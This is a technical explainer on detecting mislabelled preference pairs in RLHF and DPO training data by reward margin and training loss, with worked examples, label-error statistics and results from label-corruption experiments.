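# Filtering Suspect Preference Pairs by Reward Margin and Training Loss

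## Preference pairs, reward margins and the signs of a wrong label

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants partly on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then shifts the language model towards responses like the preferred one. Many of these labels are wrong or arbitrary. One group of methods looks for suspect comparisons automatically. A model scores both responses, and if the scores strongly favour the rejected response, the developer drops the comparison or gives it less weight. This is inexpensive and needs no new human labels. But the scoring model also makes mistakes, and when its scores contradict a correct label, the developer can't tell from the scores that the label isn't wrong.

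### How models learn from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response is better. The response labelled better is called chosen and the other rejected, even if the label is wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered the pairs for HH-RLHF, a dataset used in much of the work on label errors. Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply when they wanted help and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. It recorded no ties and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight, so the data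 don't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

The older way of using such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the language model that will answer users, so that its responses score highly while the policy stays close to the original model.

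Reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that the probability of the label is

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, m. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and a negative margin means that the scores contradict the label. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

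loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A large margin therefore doesn't show that the chosen response is good, since both responses may be very bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the reinforcement learning stage: the best possible policy π multiplies the probability that the frozen starting model π₀ gives each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The constant β sets the penalty for drifting. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit margin:

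m = β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)].

The DPO loss is also −log σ(m), but m is now the implicit margin instead of the reward margin. A positive implicit margin means that training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Before the first training step, π equals π₀, so every implicit margin is zero and every loss is log 2, about 0.69. Neither value can therefore be used to identify suspect pairs until the policy has learned something from the data, including the wrong labels.

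The formula also explains why wrong labels do damage. In DPO, each pair's effect on the policy is proportional to σ(−m), which approaches 1 when the policy strongly contradicts the label and 0 when it strongly agrees. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because the language model can degenerate without it. However, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that the weighting can also amplify wrongly labelled pairs, which should count least.

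### Three pairs from HH-RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows three pairs from the dataset with their reward margins, averaged over ten reward models. In the first, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," while the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice on breaking up the material, reviewing it daily and getting enough rest. In the second, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running, and the rejected one asks what kind of program. In the third, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address.

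| Pair | Margin | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.003 | 5.86 |
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.501 | 0.69 |
| Singer's address | 9.16 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The loss log(1 + e^(−m)) falls as the margin m rises, so sorting pairs from lowest to highest margin gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest loss. Researchers who work with reward models describe discarding pairs with low margins. Researchers who study wrong labels in image classification describe small-loss selection, which means keeping the examples with the lowest training loss on the assumption that wrong labels produce high loss. These rules are equivalent when they use the same model and this loss function, but they can select different pairs when the margins and losses come from different models or when a method adds other terms to the loss.

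Few readers would agree with the label on the first pair. The label on the second pair isn't wrong in any useful sense. The ten models' margins for this pair had a standard deviation of 0.22, about eighty times the mean, so whether the average falls just above or below zero is a matter of chance. Wang and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so clear cases like the first don't show how often a strongly negative margin indicates a real mistake.

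### Why labels go wrong

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three experienced members of their laboratory relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs. Unlike the original crowd workers, these three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they judged the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs and both bad in another 25%.

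Some of the reversals are plain mistakes. One user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions; the chosen reply keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one proposes dancing, a hike or cooking together. The "both are bad" pairs arise because workers must pick a reply even when neither is good. When a user planning a burglary asks whether to go late at night, and both replies discuss the practicalities, a worker has little basis for choosing. The prompts also cause problems. Some are bare greetings, some ask the model to guess the user's eye colour, and in long conversations a poor early reply spoils everything after it.

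Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements among the three relabellers to mislabelling. Nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria (such as whether to prefer a quick answer or a clarifying question first), and different thresholds for how bad a flaw has to be to matter.

Larger datasets show the same thing. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several annotators had judged each pair. Excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Verbosity was the most common reason, contributing to 38% and 44% of the disagreements the researchers examined. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. A label that reflects one person's preference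 for short answers is accurate for that person, and counting it as wrong means treating somebody else's taste as the standard.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many annotations express no real preference. In its experiments, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Pairs annotated without a real preference may have no true label to recover. The theoretical work in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats mislabelled data, where some labels are reversed, separately from uncertain data, where labels are closer to random guesses.

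### How often labels are wrong

Papers on filtering usually motivate it with rates of agreement between people who label preferences, and two studies are cited repeatedly. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on about 63% of some 320 test comparisons, where chance would give 50%. They suspected the sample was poor, since their own reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, hired without the screening test, did so 77.3% of the time.

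Experts also disagree. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison.

These numbers measure how often labelers agree, and converting them to error rates requires assumptions. If every pair has one right answer and two labelers err independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each labeler errs on about 16% of pairs, well below the 27.4% on which they disagree. Anthropic's 63% implies an error rate of 37% for the crowd workers if the researchers were always right, or about 25% for each group if both were equally fallible. These estimates are meaningless if many pairs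 have no right answer.

The most quoted range, 20–40%, needs similar care. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled it from earlier work: 19–37% for human labels, roughly 15–41% for labels from AI judges and 21–37% for labels from reward models. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of experts. However, their human figure matches the rates at which labelers of equal standing disagreed with one another in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The 58 labelers in that study, mostly graduate students, agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie and 63% when ties counted, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The higher rate includes cases where one person saw a tie and the other a winner.

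The reward-model figures are also awkward because they count each disagreement between a model's scores and a human label as the model's error, while a filter treats the same disagreement as evidence that the label is wrong.

Papers that repeat the range have blurred these distinctions. Liang and colleagues give it as the level of "preference noise", and *PORT* (2026) cites them for the claim that 20–40% of annotations in commonly used datasets contain "labeling errors". The evidence does not support that wording. The relabelling by Yeh and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement for HH-RLHF, but it covered only 160 pairs, so sampling error alone gives its 25% estimate a range of about 18% to 32%.

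### The choices in building a filter

Any filter needs a filtering model, the model whose scores or losses determine which pairs are kept. It can be a reward model trained on the suspect dataset, but such a model has also learned from the wrong labels. Averaging several such models makes the scores more stable but does not remove errors the models share. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, averages eight of them and also tests two outside sources of judgment: a committee of six public reward models that vote on each label, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that scores both responses. Outside models have not learned from this dataset's wrong labels, but their judgments reflect preferences in their own training data. Liang and colleagues use the policy itself, which avoids the need for a second model but means that the filter's decisions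 change as training proceeds.

A filter can use a fixed threshold or remove a fixed share of the pairs. A margin threshold of zero removes every pair whose label the filtering model contradicts, but keeps the running pair above, which has a margin of 0.0027. Gao and colleagues set their threshold on the Bradley-Terry probability and try values from 0.5 to 0.9. Requiring the label to have a probability of at least 0.8 is equivalent to requiring a margin of at least 1.39, which removes the running pair as well as the study pair. Margin thresholds do not carry over from one reward model to another, because reward models differ in the range of their scores. Removing a fixed share avoids that problem. Yeh and Li remove the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the smallest margins, and Liang and colleagues remove a set proportion with the highest losses. But somebody has to guess the proportion, and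 a 20% cut removes 20% of the pairs even from a dataset with no wrong labels. A committee of models can instead vote on each pair, removing it when more than half of the models contradict the label or only when all of them do.

The simplest way to treat a suspect pair is to remove it, but this reduces the amount of training data. *PORT* objects that removal discards the whole pair even when only some of its words are at fault. A gentler option is to give suspect pairs less weight. The training method in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reduces the influence of pairs whose margins are not robust to small changes. Liang and colleagues combine removal with a loss that suppresses the influence of pairs the policy strongly contradicts.

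The most drastic treatment reverses the label, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also use, is a partial reversal that replaces the loss at margin m with (1 − α) times that loss plus α times the loss at −m, so that α = 0 keeps the label and α = 1 reverses it. Reversal helps most when the filtering model is right; the study pair, for example, would then teach the policy to give advice. It also does the most harm when the filtering model is wrong, because it replaces a correct pair with an incorrect one, whereas removal only loses the correct pair. If both responses are bad, reversal only swaps one bad example for another.

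## What a filter can and cannot detect in theory

A filter can use the sign of the reward margin or only its size. A signed filter removes a pair when the margin falls below a threshold such as zero, so it targets pairs where the model scores the rejected response higher. A gap filter removes a pair when the two scores are close, regardless of which response is labeled as preferred.

The two are easy to confuse because the term "confidence filtering" fits either. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use it for a gap filter that keeps a pair only if the policy gives either response a probability of at least 0.6 of being better, which means an absolute margin of at least 0.41. This suits their purpose because the policy's own preference replaces the recorded label in this step. The filter would not help find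 the simplest kind of wrong label.

### Random mistakes and near ties

If an annotator presses the wrong button, the margin changes from m to −m. A gap filter uses only the margin's size, so it treats the pair as if it were labelled correctly. If such errors affect a random 25% of all pairs, they affect 25% of the near ties and 25% of the rest, so removing the near ties leaves the flip rate at 25%. Only a signed filter can detect these errors, because they change the margin's sign, for example from 3 to −3.

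Gap filters work better when labeling mistakes are concentrated among pairs with small gaps. Gao and colleagues simulate such mistakes by labeling the better response as preferred with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap comes from a gold reward model, which the experiment treats as the truth, and γ sets the amount of noise. With γ = 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets the wrong label 38% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 3 gets it 5% of the time. Removing near ties then lowers the share of wrong labels, provided that the filtering model and the gold model give small gaps to the same pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies similar noise to labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. It calls this noise more realistic than uniform flips because annotators disagree more often on ambiguous cases.

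Real datasets probably contain both kinds of mistake. A signed filter with its threshold at zero is least reliable on pairs whose two scores are close, because a small change in either score can reverse the sign.

### What random flips do to an unfiltered model

Whether random flips need filtering at all depends on what they do to a policy that trains on everything. Let P be the true probability that people prefer response A to response B, and let f be the flip rate. The recorded label favours A in two cases: A was preferred and the label survived, or B was preferred and the label flipped. The probability of a label for A is therefore

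P(1 − f) + (1 − P)f = P + (1 − 2P)f.

Liang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected DPO loss reproduces this probability. If 80% of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels flip, the policy learns 0.65 instead of 0.8, and its implicit margin falls from 1.39 to 0.62. In general, flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the distance between P and one half by (1 − 2f), so the learned probability moves towards one half but reaches it only when f is one half.

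Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, which is correct if the aim is to recover P. But with enough data, a policy trained with 25% of labels flipped at random still favours the response that most people favour, though less strongly.

This depends on the flips being equally likely in both directions. Qu and colleagues allow a different flip rate for each true preference, and both rates may vary from pair to pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer a long, careful answer to a short one, but hurried annotators misrecord that preference 40% of the time and the opposite preference only 10% of the time. The long answer then gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 of the labels, so the policy learns the wrong preference, and more data only reinforces it. Liang and colleagues argue that the distinction between one rate and two disappears in preference data, because swapping the order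 of the responses also swaps the label. That holds for errors that depend on which response came first, but not for errors that depend on what the responses contain.

The amount of data needed can also be large. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyzes policies trained for a limited number of steps on examples that form two clusters. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error stays near zero until the flip rate f comes close to one half. Otherwise, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2f)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with data that has no flipped labels, that is four times as many pairs at a flip rate of 25%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

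Its experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, follow the same pattern. Accuracy declined at lower flip rates on statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions" than on a behaviour whose two sides were more than three times as far apart in the model's representations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had labels that differed from the noiseless ones. The relation between data and performance kept the same form, though the fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

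### How wrong labels gain influence

Filtering can still help, then, because datasets are limited and because a large policy can fit wrong labels one by one. DPO's loss pushes the policy to do so as training goes on. DPO's weight σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair at the start. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and the policy has learned the true preference on every pair with an implicit margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair now has a weight of 0.12 and a wrongly labelled one 0.88, so the wrong quarter of the data supplies 71% of the total weight.

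If the policy cannot treat the mislabelled pairs separately, the two groups balance at a margin of 1.10. At that margin, the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.75, so the 75% of pairs that are correctly labelled, at weight 0.25, offset the 25% that are mislabelled, at weight 0.75. This is the formula above with P = 1. A policy with enough capacity can lower its loss further by memorising the mislabelled pairs, so that it reverses its preference only on those pairs. The changes this requires may damage its answers to similar prompts.

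Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that training goes through these stages even in a linear classifier. They considered two overlapping clusters of points with some labels replaced at random, and slightly fewer dimensions than examples. At first all examples have about equal influence, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of training and the classifier improves even on the mislabelled points. As the classifier fits the correct examples, they lose influence and the mislabelled ones gain it, and in the limit of endless training the classifier memorises every wrong label. Preference training usually stops long before that limit (Qu and colleagues, for instance, make a single pass through the data), so the theorem shows a tendency towards memorisation but not how far it goes in practice.

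### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An invented example shows what a signed filter gains and loses. Of 1,000 pairs, 250 are mislabelled. The filtering model scores the truly better response higher on 80% of the pairs, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

| | Filtering model right | Filtering model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 750 correct labels | 600 kept | 150 removed |
| 250 wrong labels | 200 removed | 50 kept |

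Removing every contradicted pair leaves 650 pairs and cuts the share of wrong labels from 25% to 7.7%. Of the 350 pairs removed, 150 had correct labels.

Filtering does harm only among the 200 pairs that the filtering model gets wrong. It removes the 150 that were labeled correctly and keeps the 50 that were labeled incorrectly. Every label left in the dataset now matches the filtering model's scores, so nothing in the remaining data can correct the model's errors. If the 200 pairs share a subject, such as medicine doses, a policy trained on the filtered data will learn the wrong preference on that subject, while one trained on the unfiltered data would have learned the right one.

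Filtering leaves a cleaner but smaller dataset. As a rough way to weigh these effects, N pairs with flip rate f are worth about N(1 − 2f)² correctly labelled pairs. The original 1,000 pairs are then worth 250 clean pairs, and the 650 filtered pairs are worth 465. If the filtering model is right on only 60% of pairs, 550 pairs remain, 18.2% of them wrong, and they are worth 223 clean pairs, less than the unfiltered data. In this example, filtering helps only if the model is right on more than 62.5% of pairs. Any model that does better than chance lowers the share of wrong labels, so a lower share doesn't show that filtering was worthwhile. The estimate also assumes that the remaining errors are scattered at random, so it overstates the benefit of a filter whose errors concentrate on particular subjects.

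Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since the filtering model may share the annotators' mistakes or tastes, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose the filtering model is still 80% accurate but repeats 150 of the annotators' 250 errors. It contradicts the other 100 wrong labels, and its remaining 50 errors fall on correct labels. The filter now keeps 850 pairs, 17.6% of them mislabeled.

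| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the filtering model agrees with | 65% | 85% |
| Removed labels that were really wrong | 57% | 67% |
| Pairs kept | 650 | 850 |
| Kept labels that are wrong | 7.7% | 17.6% |

A developer who checked only how often the filtering model agrees with the dataset, or only a sample of the removed pairs, would choose the filter with shared errors. It agrees with more labels, and a larger share of the pairs it removes should be removed. Its weakness is the wrong labels it keeps, so a check has to include the pairs it keeps as well.

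*Learning Where It Matters* tests patterned errors as well as random flips. It reverses labels according to response length, so that the data favour shorter responses. A filtering model trained on such data may learn the same bias, in which case the reversed labels will have positive margins.

Reversing contradicted labels instead of removing them gives the same result in both versions of the example. All 1,000 labels then match the filtering model's scores, so 200 are wrong, a small improvement on the original 250. The annotators' judgments no longer affect the labels.

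### Thresholds below zero

Filtering models are usually more accurate when the gap between the scores is large, and a threshold below zero takes advantage of this. Suppose again that errors are independent, and that the filtering model is right on 96% of the 500 pairs with large gaps and 64% of the 500 with small gaps, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. A quarter of the labels in each group are wrong.

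If the filter removes only the contradictions with large gaps, it takes out 120 wrong labels and 15 correct ones. Of the 865 pairs it keeps, 15% are wrong. Compared with a threshold of zero, it keeps 135 more correct labels but also 80 more wrong ones. Raising the threshold above zero removes more of both. A threshold high enough to remove every pair with a small gap as well as every contradiction leaves 365 pairs with only five wrong labels, but discards 390 correct ones.

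A threshold below zero therefore keeps correctly labeled pairs when the filtering model gives them a margin near zero. It still removes the 15 correctly labeled pairs with strongly negative margins, and there may be many more of these if the model has a systematic bias.

### Soft weights

Removal also introduces error when people really do differ. If 80% of people prefer A, some labels for B accurately report what the other 20% prefer. A filtering model that scores A higher removes every label for B, and the policy's best-fitting probability for A becomes 1 when it should be 0.8. Unfiltered training with 25% random flips gives 0.65, which is too low.

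Qu and colleagues derive the weights that would restore the true value. The weight of a label for A, divided by the weight of a label for B, should equal the true odds of A divided by the recorded odds. Here that ratio is 4 divided by 1.86, or about 2.15, so a label for B should count for almost half as much as a label for A. The formula requires the true preference, so it can't be applied directly.

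A practical substitute is to multiply each pair's loss by σ(m), the probability that the policy gives to the label. Combined with DPO's weight of σ(−m), this makes a pair's influence greatest when its margin is zero and close to zero when the policy gives the label a probability near 0 or 1. At a margin of −5.86, the influence drops from 0.997 under DPO alone to 0.003. The pair stays in the dataset, however, and regains influence if the policy changes.

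Qu and colleagues compared this fixed rule with weights produced by a small network, which they trained to make the policy's preferences stable when a prompt was translated into Chinese and back. The learned weights gave a higher win rate against ordinary DPO than the fixed rule did in five of six settings. The researchers had flipped some labels in a summarization dataset (TL;DR) and in HH-RLHF, so they could compare the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs. The last column below is calculated from those averages.

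| Dataset | Flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On summaries with 20% flips, weighting halves the influence of the flipped pairs. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, it changes almost nothing. The method is least effective when the labels are worst, because its signals come from a policy trained on those labels. The HH-RLHF figures understate the problem in one respect and may overstate it in another, because the dataset had many doubtful labels before anyone flipped any. Some "unflipped" pairs therefore deserve a low weight, and some flipped pairs are now correct.

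### Repeated rounds

Some methods alternate between training and filtering, in the hope that a better policy will make a better filter. Another round helps only to the extent that the new filter makes different mistakes from the previous one. In the worked example, running the same filtering model again on the 650 kept pairs would remove nothing, since all their labels match its predictions. A different model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would keep 480 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong labels to 2%.

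A filtering model retrained on its own selection is not independent in this way. Of the 200 pairs the first model got wrong, the new training data include only 50, all with wrong labels. The new model may still improve by generalising from the 600 correct pairs, and if it filters the whole dataset again, it can recover some of the correct labels that the first round discarded. Retraining can also reinforce the first model's mistakes, which is known as confirmation bias.

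Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, alternates between training the policy and filtering the preference pairs. They show that this process converges because neither step can raise the total loss. But that loss measures how well the policy fits the labels kept at the time, so it would fall just as reliably if the policy settled on a consistent set of wrong labels.

### The assumption behind small-loss selection

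With the DPO loss, small-loss selection is a signed filter that scores the training data using the policy being trained on it. A fully trained policy may have memorised the wrong labels, in which case their loss is low too. The filter therefore has to be applied earlier in training, on the assumption that networks learn the patterns common to many examples before they memorise exceptions, and that wrong labels have higher losses during this interval.

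The evidence for this came from image classification. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels or images with noise. With random labels, accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The researchers also trained a network for a single pass from 100 different starting points. With real data, it repeatedly classified the same examples correctly and the same ones incorrectly, so some examples are consistently easier than others. Later methods used the loss early in training to pick out clean examples. One of these is co-teaching, in which two networks select data for each other.

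Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, showed when the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones. Their theory assumes that every example has one true class and that the chance of a given error depends only on that class. A network that fits the noisy data perfectly then outputs the frequencies of the noisy labels within the example's true class. With two classes and equal flip rates, correct labels have the lower loss whenever the flip rate is below one half. At a flip rate of 25%, for example, the network gives a correct label a probability of 0.75 and a wrong one 0.25, so the losses are 0.29 and 1.39. With more classes, the correct label must be more common than any wrong one. When Gui and colleagues broke this condition in an experiment, some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones.

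Real networks only approximate this ideal, but the separation is still guaranteed if every output is within (1 − 2f)/2 of its ideal value. This tolerance is 0.25 at a flip rate of 25% and 0.10 at 40%. Gui and colleagues found that networks trained on more data separated the labels better, and that an example's average loss over all of training was a steadier guide than its loss at any one moment. They ranked examples within each class because they found that losses weren't comparable between classes. A single cutoff for preference pairs could have the same problem, since it would remove more pairs from subjects on which people often disagree.

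Disagreement also makes the basic condition harder to meet. Liang and colleagues compare a correctly labelled pair with a mislabelled one, where people favour the better response with probabilities P₁ and P₂. To guarantee that the correct label has the lower DPO loss, the policy's probabilities must lie within

(1 − 2f)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of their ideal values. If everyone agrees on both pairs, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as Gui and colleagues' condition for two classes. At a flip rate of 30% it allows an error of 0.20. If only 60% of people favour the better response in each pair, the allowance shrinks to 0.04, which is a lot to ask of a policy in the middle of training. This is why ROPO filters with a modified loss instead of the ordinary DPO loss.

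All this theory concerns errors that do not depend on the content of the example. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for images whose true classes were known and found that people's errors depended on the image. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) observes that methods built on the early-learning assumption often work better on random noise than on realistic noise.

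Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They gathered mislabelled images from web searches, had people check the labels, and built training sets with fixed error rates from 0% to 80%. With artificially flipped labels, accuracy rose during training and then fell sharply, as in the earlier work. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and for photographs of car models it was close to zero, so there was little sign of an early phase in which the network learned the patterns but not the mistakes. Web errors did less harm than artificial ones but were harder to counter. With half the labels wrong, a method that prioritises low-loss examples and blends images raised the best accuracy by 16.3% on artificial errors and by 2.4% on web errors. Annotators' mistakes about text may behave differently from search engines' mistakes about images, but they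 too are likely to depend on the content.

### Why rare but correct labels look wrong

A high loss means that the model did not learn to predict this label from the rest of the data. This happens when the label is wrong, but also when the label is correct and the example is unusual. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why the two cases are hard to tell apart. He models data as a mixture of subpopulations, some common and a long tail of them rare, so a typical dataset contains exactly one example from each of many subpopulations. If the label of such an example doesn't follow from the other examples, the model can fit it only by memorising it, and the loss stays high until it does.

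A wrong label on a common kind of example is easier to detect, because many similar examples indicate what the label should have been, so small-loss selection should work on familiar prompts. But suppose a dataset contains only one question about an obscure programming library, and the short answer is correct while the long one uses a function that doesn't exist. A policy that has learned to favour longer, fuller answers will contradict the correct label, and no other pair in the data can show that the policy is wrong. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, states more generally that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

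Losing these examples can substantially raise the error rate. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. In a task with ten equally common classes, a learner that fails to fit these lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of roughly 15%. The calculation assumes that the lone examples' recorded labels are more likely right than wrong, so it doesn't apply to data in which most labels on rare prompts are wrong.

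The examples that small-loss selection keeps also tend to be easy. Liu and colleagues point out that the model already predicts their labels well, so they produce small gradients and slow learning. They add that the selection may lack the variety needed for new data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, puts rare subpopulations at perhaps 5–10% of a dataset. Removing them sharply lowers accuracy on test examples of the same kinds and leaves accuracy on the others unchanged, so an average score over mostly ordinary prompts can improve while the policy gets worse at unusual ones.

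## Artificially corrupted labels: filtering with a separate reward model

Preference datasets don't mark which labels are wrong, so nobody can count how many a filter catches. Yeh and Li acknowledge this limit in their benchmark. They can test whether cleaned data improves a policy, but they can't measure what share of the unreliable pairs a method finds or how many sound pairs it removes by mistake. Researchers get around the problem by starting with labels they treat as correct and corrupting a known share of them. Gao and colleagues at Google ran an early experiment of this kind, using a reward model as the filter.

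### How the errors were planted

The experiment covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying to users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each task, Gao and colleagues trained a gold reward model on the human preference pairs, using T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. The policy, T5-Large (770 million parameters), wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher gold score counted as the better one, so the human labels affected which response was correct only through the gold model.

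Gao and colleagues then corrupted the labels in three ways. Random flips reverse each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise follows the previous section's rule, picking the better response with probability σ(gap/γ). Gaussian noise adds a random error with standard deviation δ to each gold score and labels the pair by the altered scores, which imitates a labeler who relies on an imprecise reward model. The label is wrong when the difference between the two errors outweighs the true gap.

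The researchers raised γ and δ in small steps until the share of wrong labels reached a target between 5% and 50%. For 20% wrong labels on summaries, they needed γ = 0.9 and δ = 1.55. These settings imply the following chances of a wrong label:

| Gap between gold scores | Random flips | Stochastic noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | 9% |

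### How much damage wrong labels do

Gao and colleagues trained the policy with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's response above the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong. At 50%, the labels are random, and training on them left the policy slightly worse than the starting model.

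Given the shape of this curve, filtering that cuts the flip rate from 45% to 35% should help far more than filtering that cuts it from 20% to 10%.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports a less steep decline on the same two kinds of task. The table gives DPO's win rates against the starting model for two base models.

| Task and base model | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
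|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, first model | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Dialogue, second model | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Summaries, first model | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, second model | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The two curves start from different error rates. These flips were added to human labels, which already contained errors, whereas Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by definition. If a quarter of the dialogue labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. On that scale, win rate fell 5 to 7 points between 25% and 35%, and about 10 points between 35% and 45%. That is closer to Gao and colleagues' curve, though still less steep at the high end.

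Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between the three kinds of noise at any given flip rate. They concluded that the rate of errors matters and the type doesn't, which seems too strong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the labels of 30% of the pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the models' scores largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. In the smaller of two models, swapping the large-margin pairs reversed the preference on 23% of pairs. Swapping the small-margin pairs reversed it on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%).

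A difference in design probably accounts for this. Under all three of Gao and colleagues' rules, each label has at most a 50% chance of being wrong as long as the overall flip rate is below one half. Wu gave every close pair the wrong label, so those pairs consistently trained the model to prefer the worse answer. A labeler who always picks the longer of two similar answers would produce errors somewhere between these two cases.

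### What filtering by confidence achieved

Before trying a filter, Gao and colleagues tested two standard ways to stop a model from fitting noise. Raising β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, generally didn't help, and it sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries with random or stochastic noise. Raising dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, markedly reduced performance.

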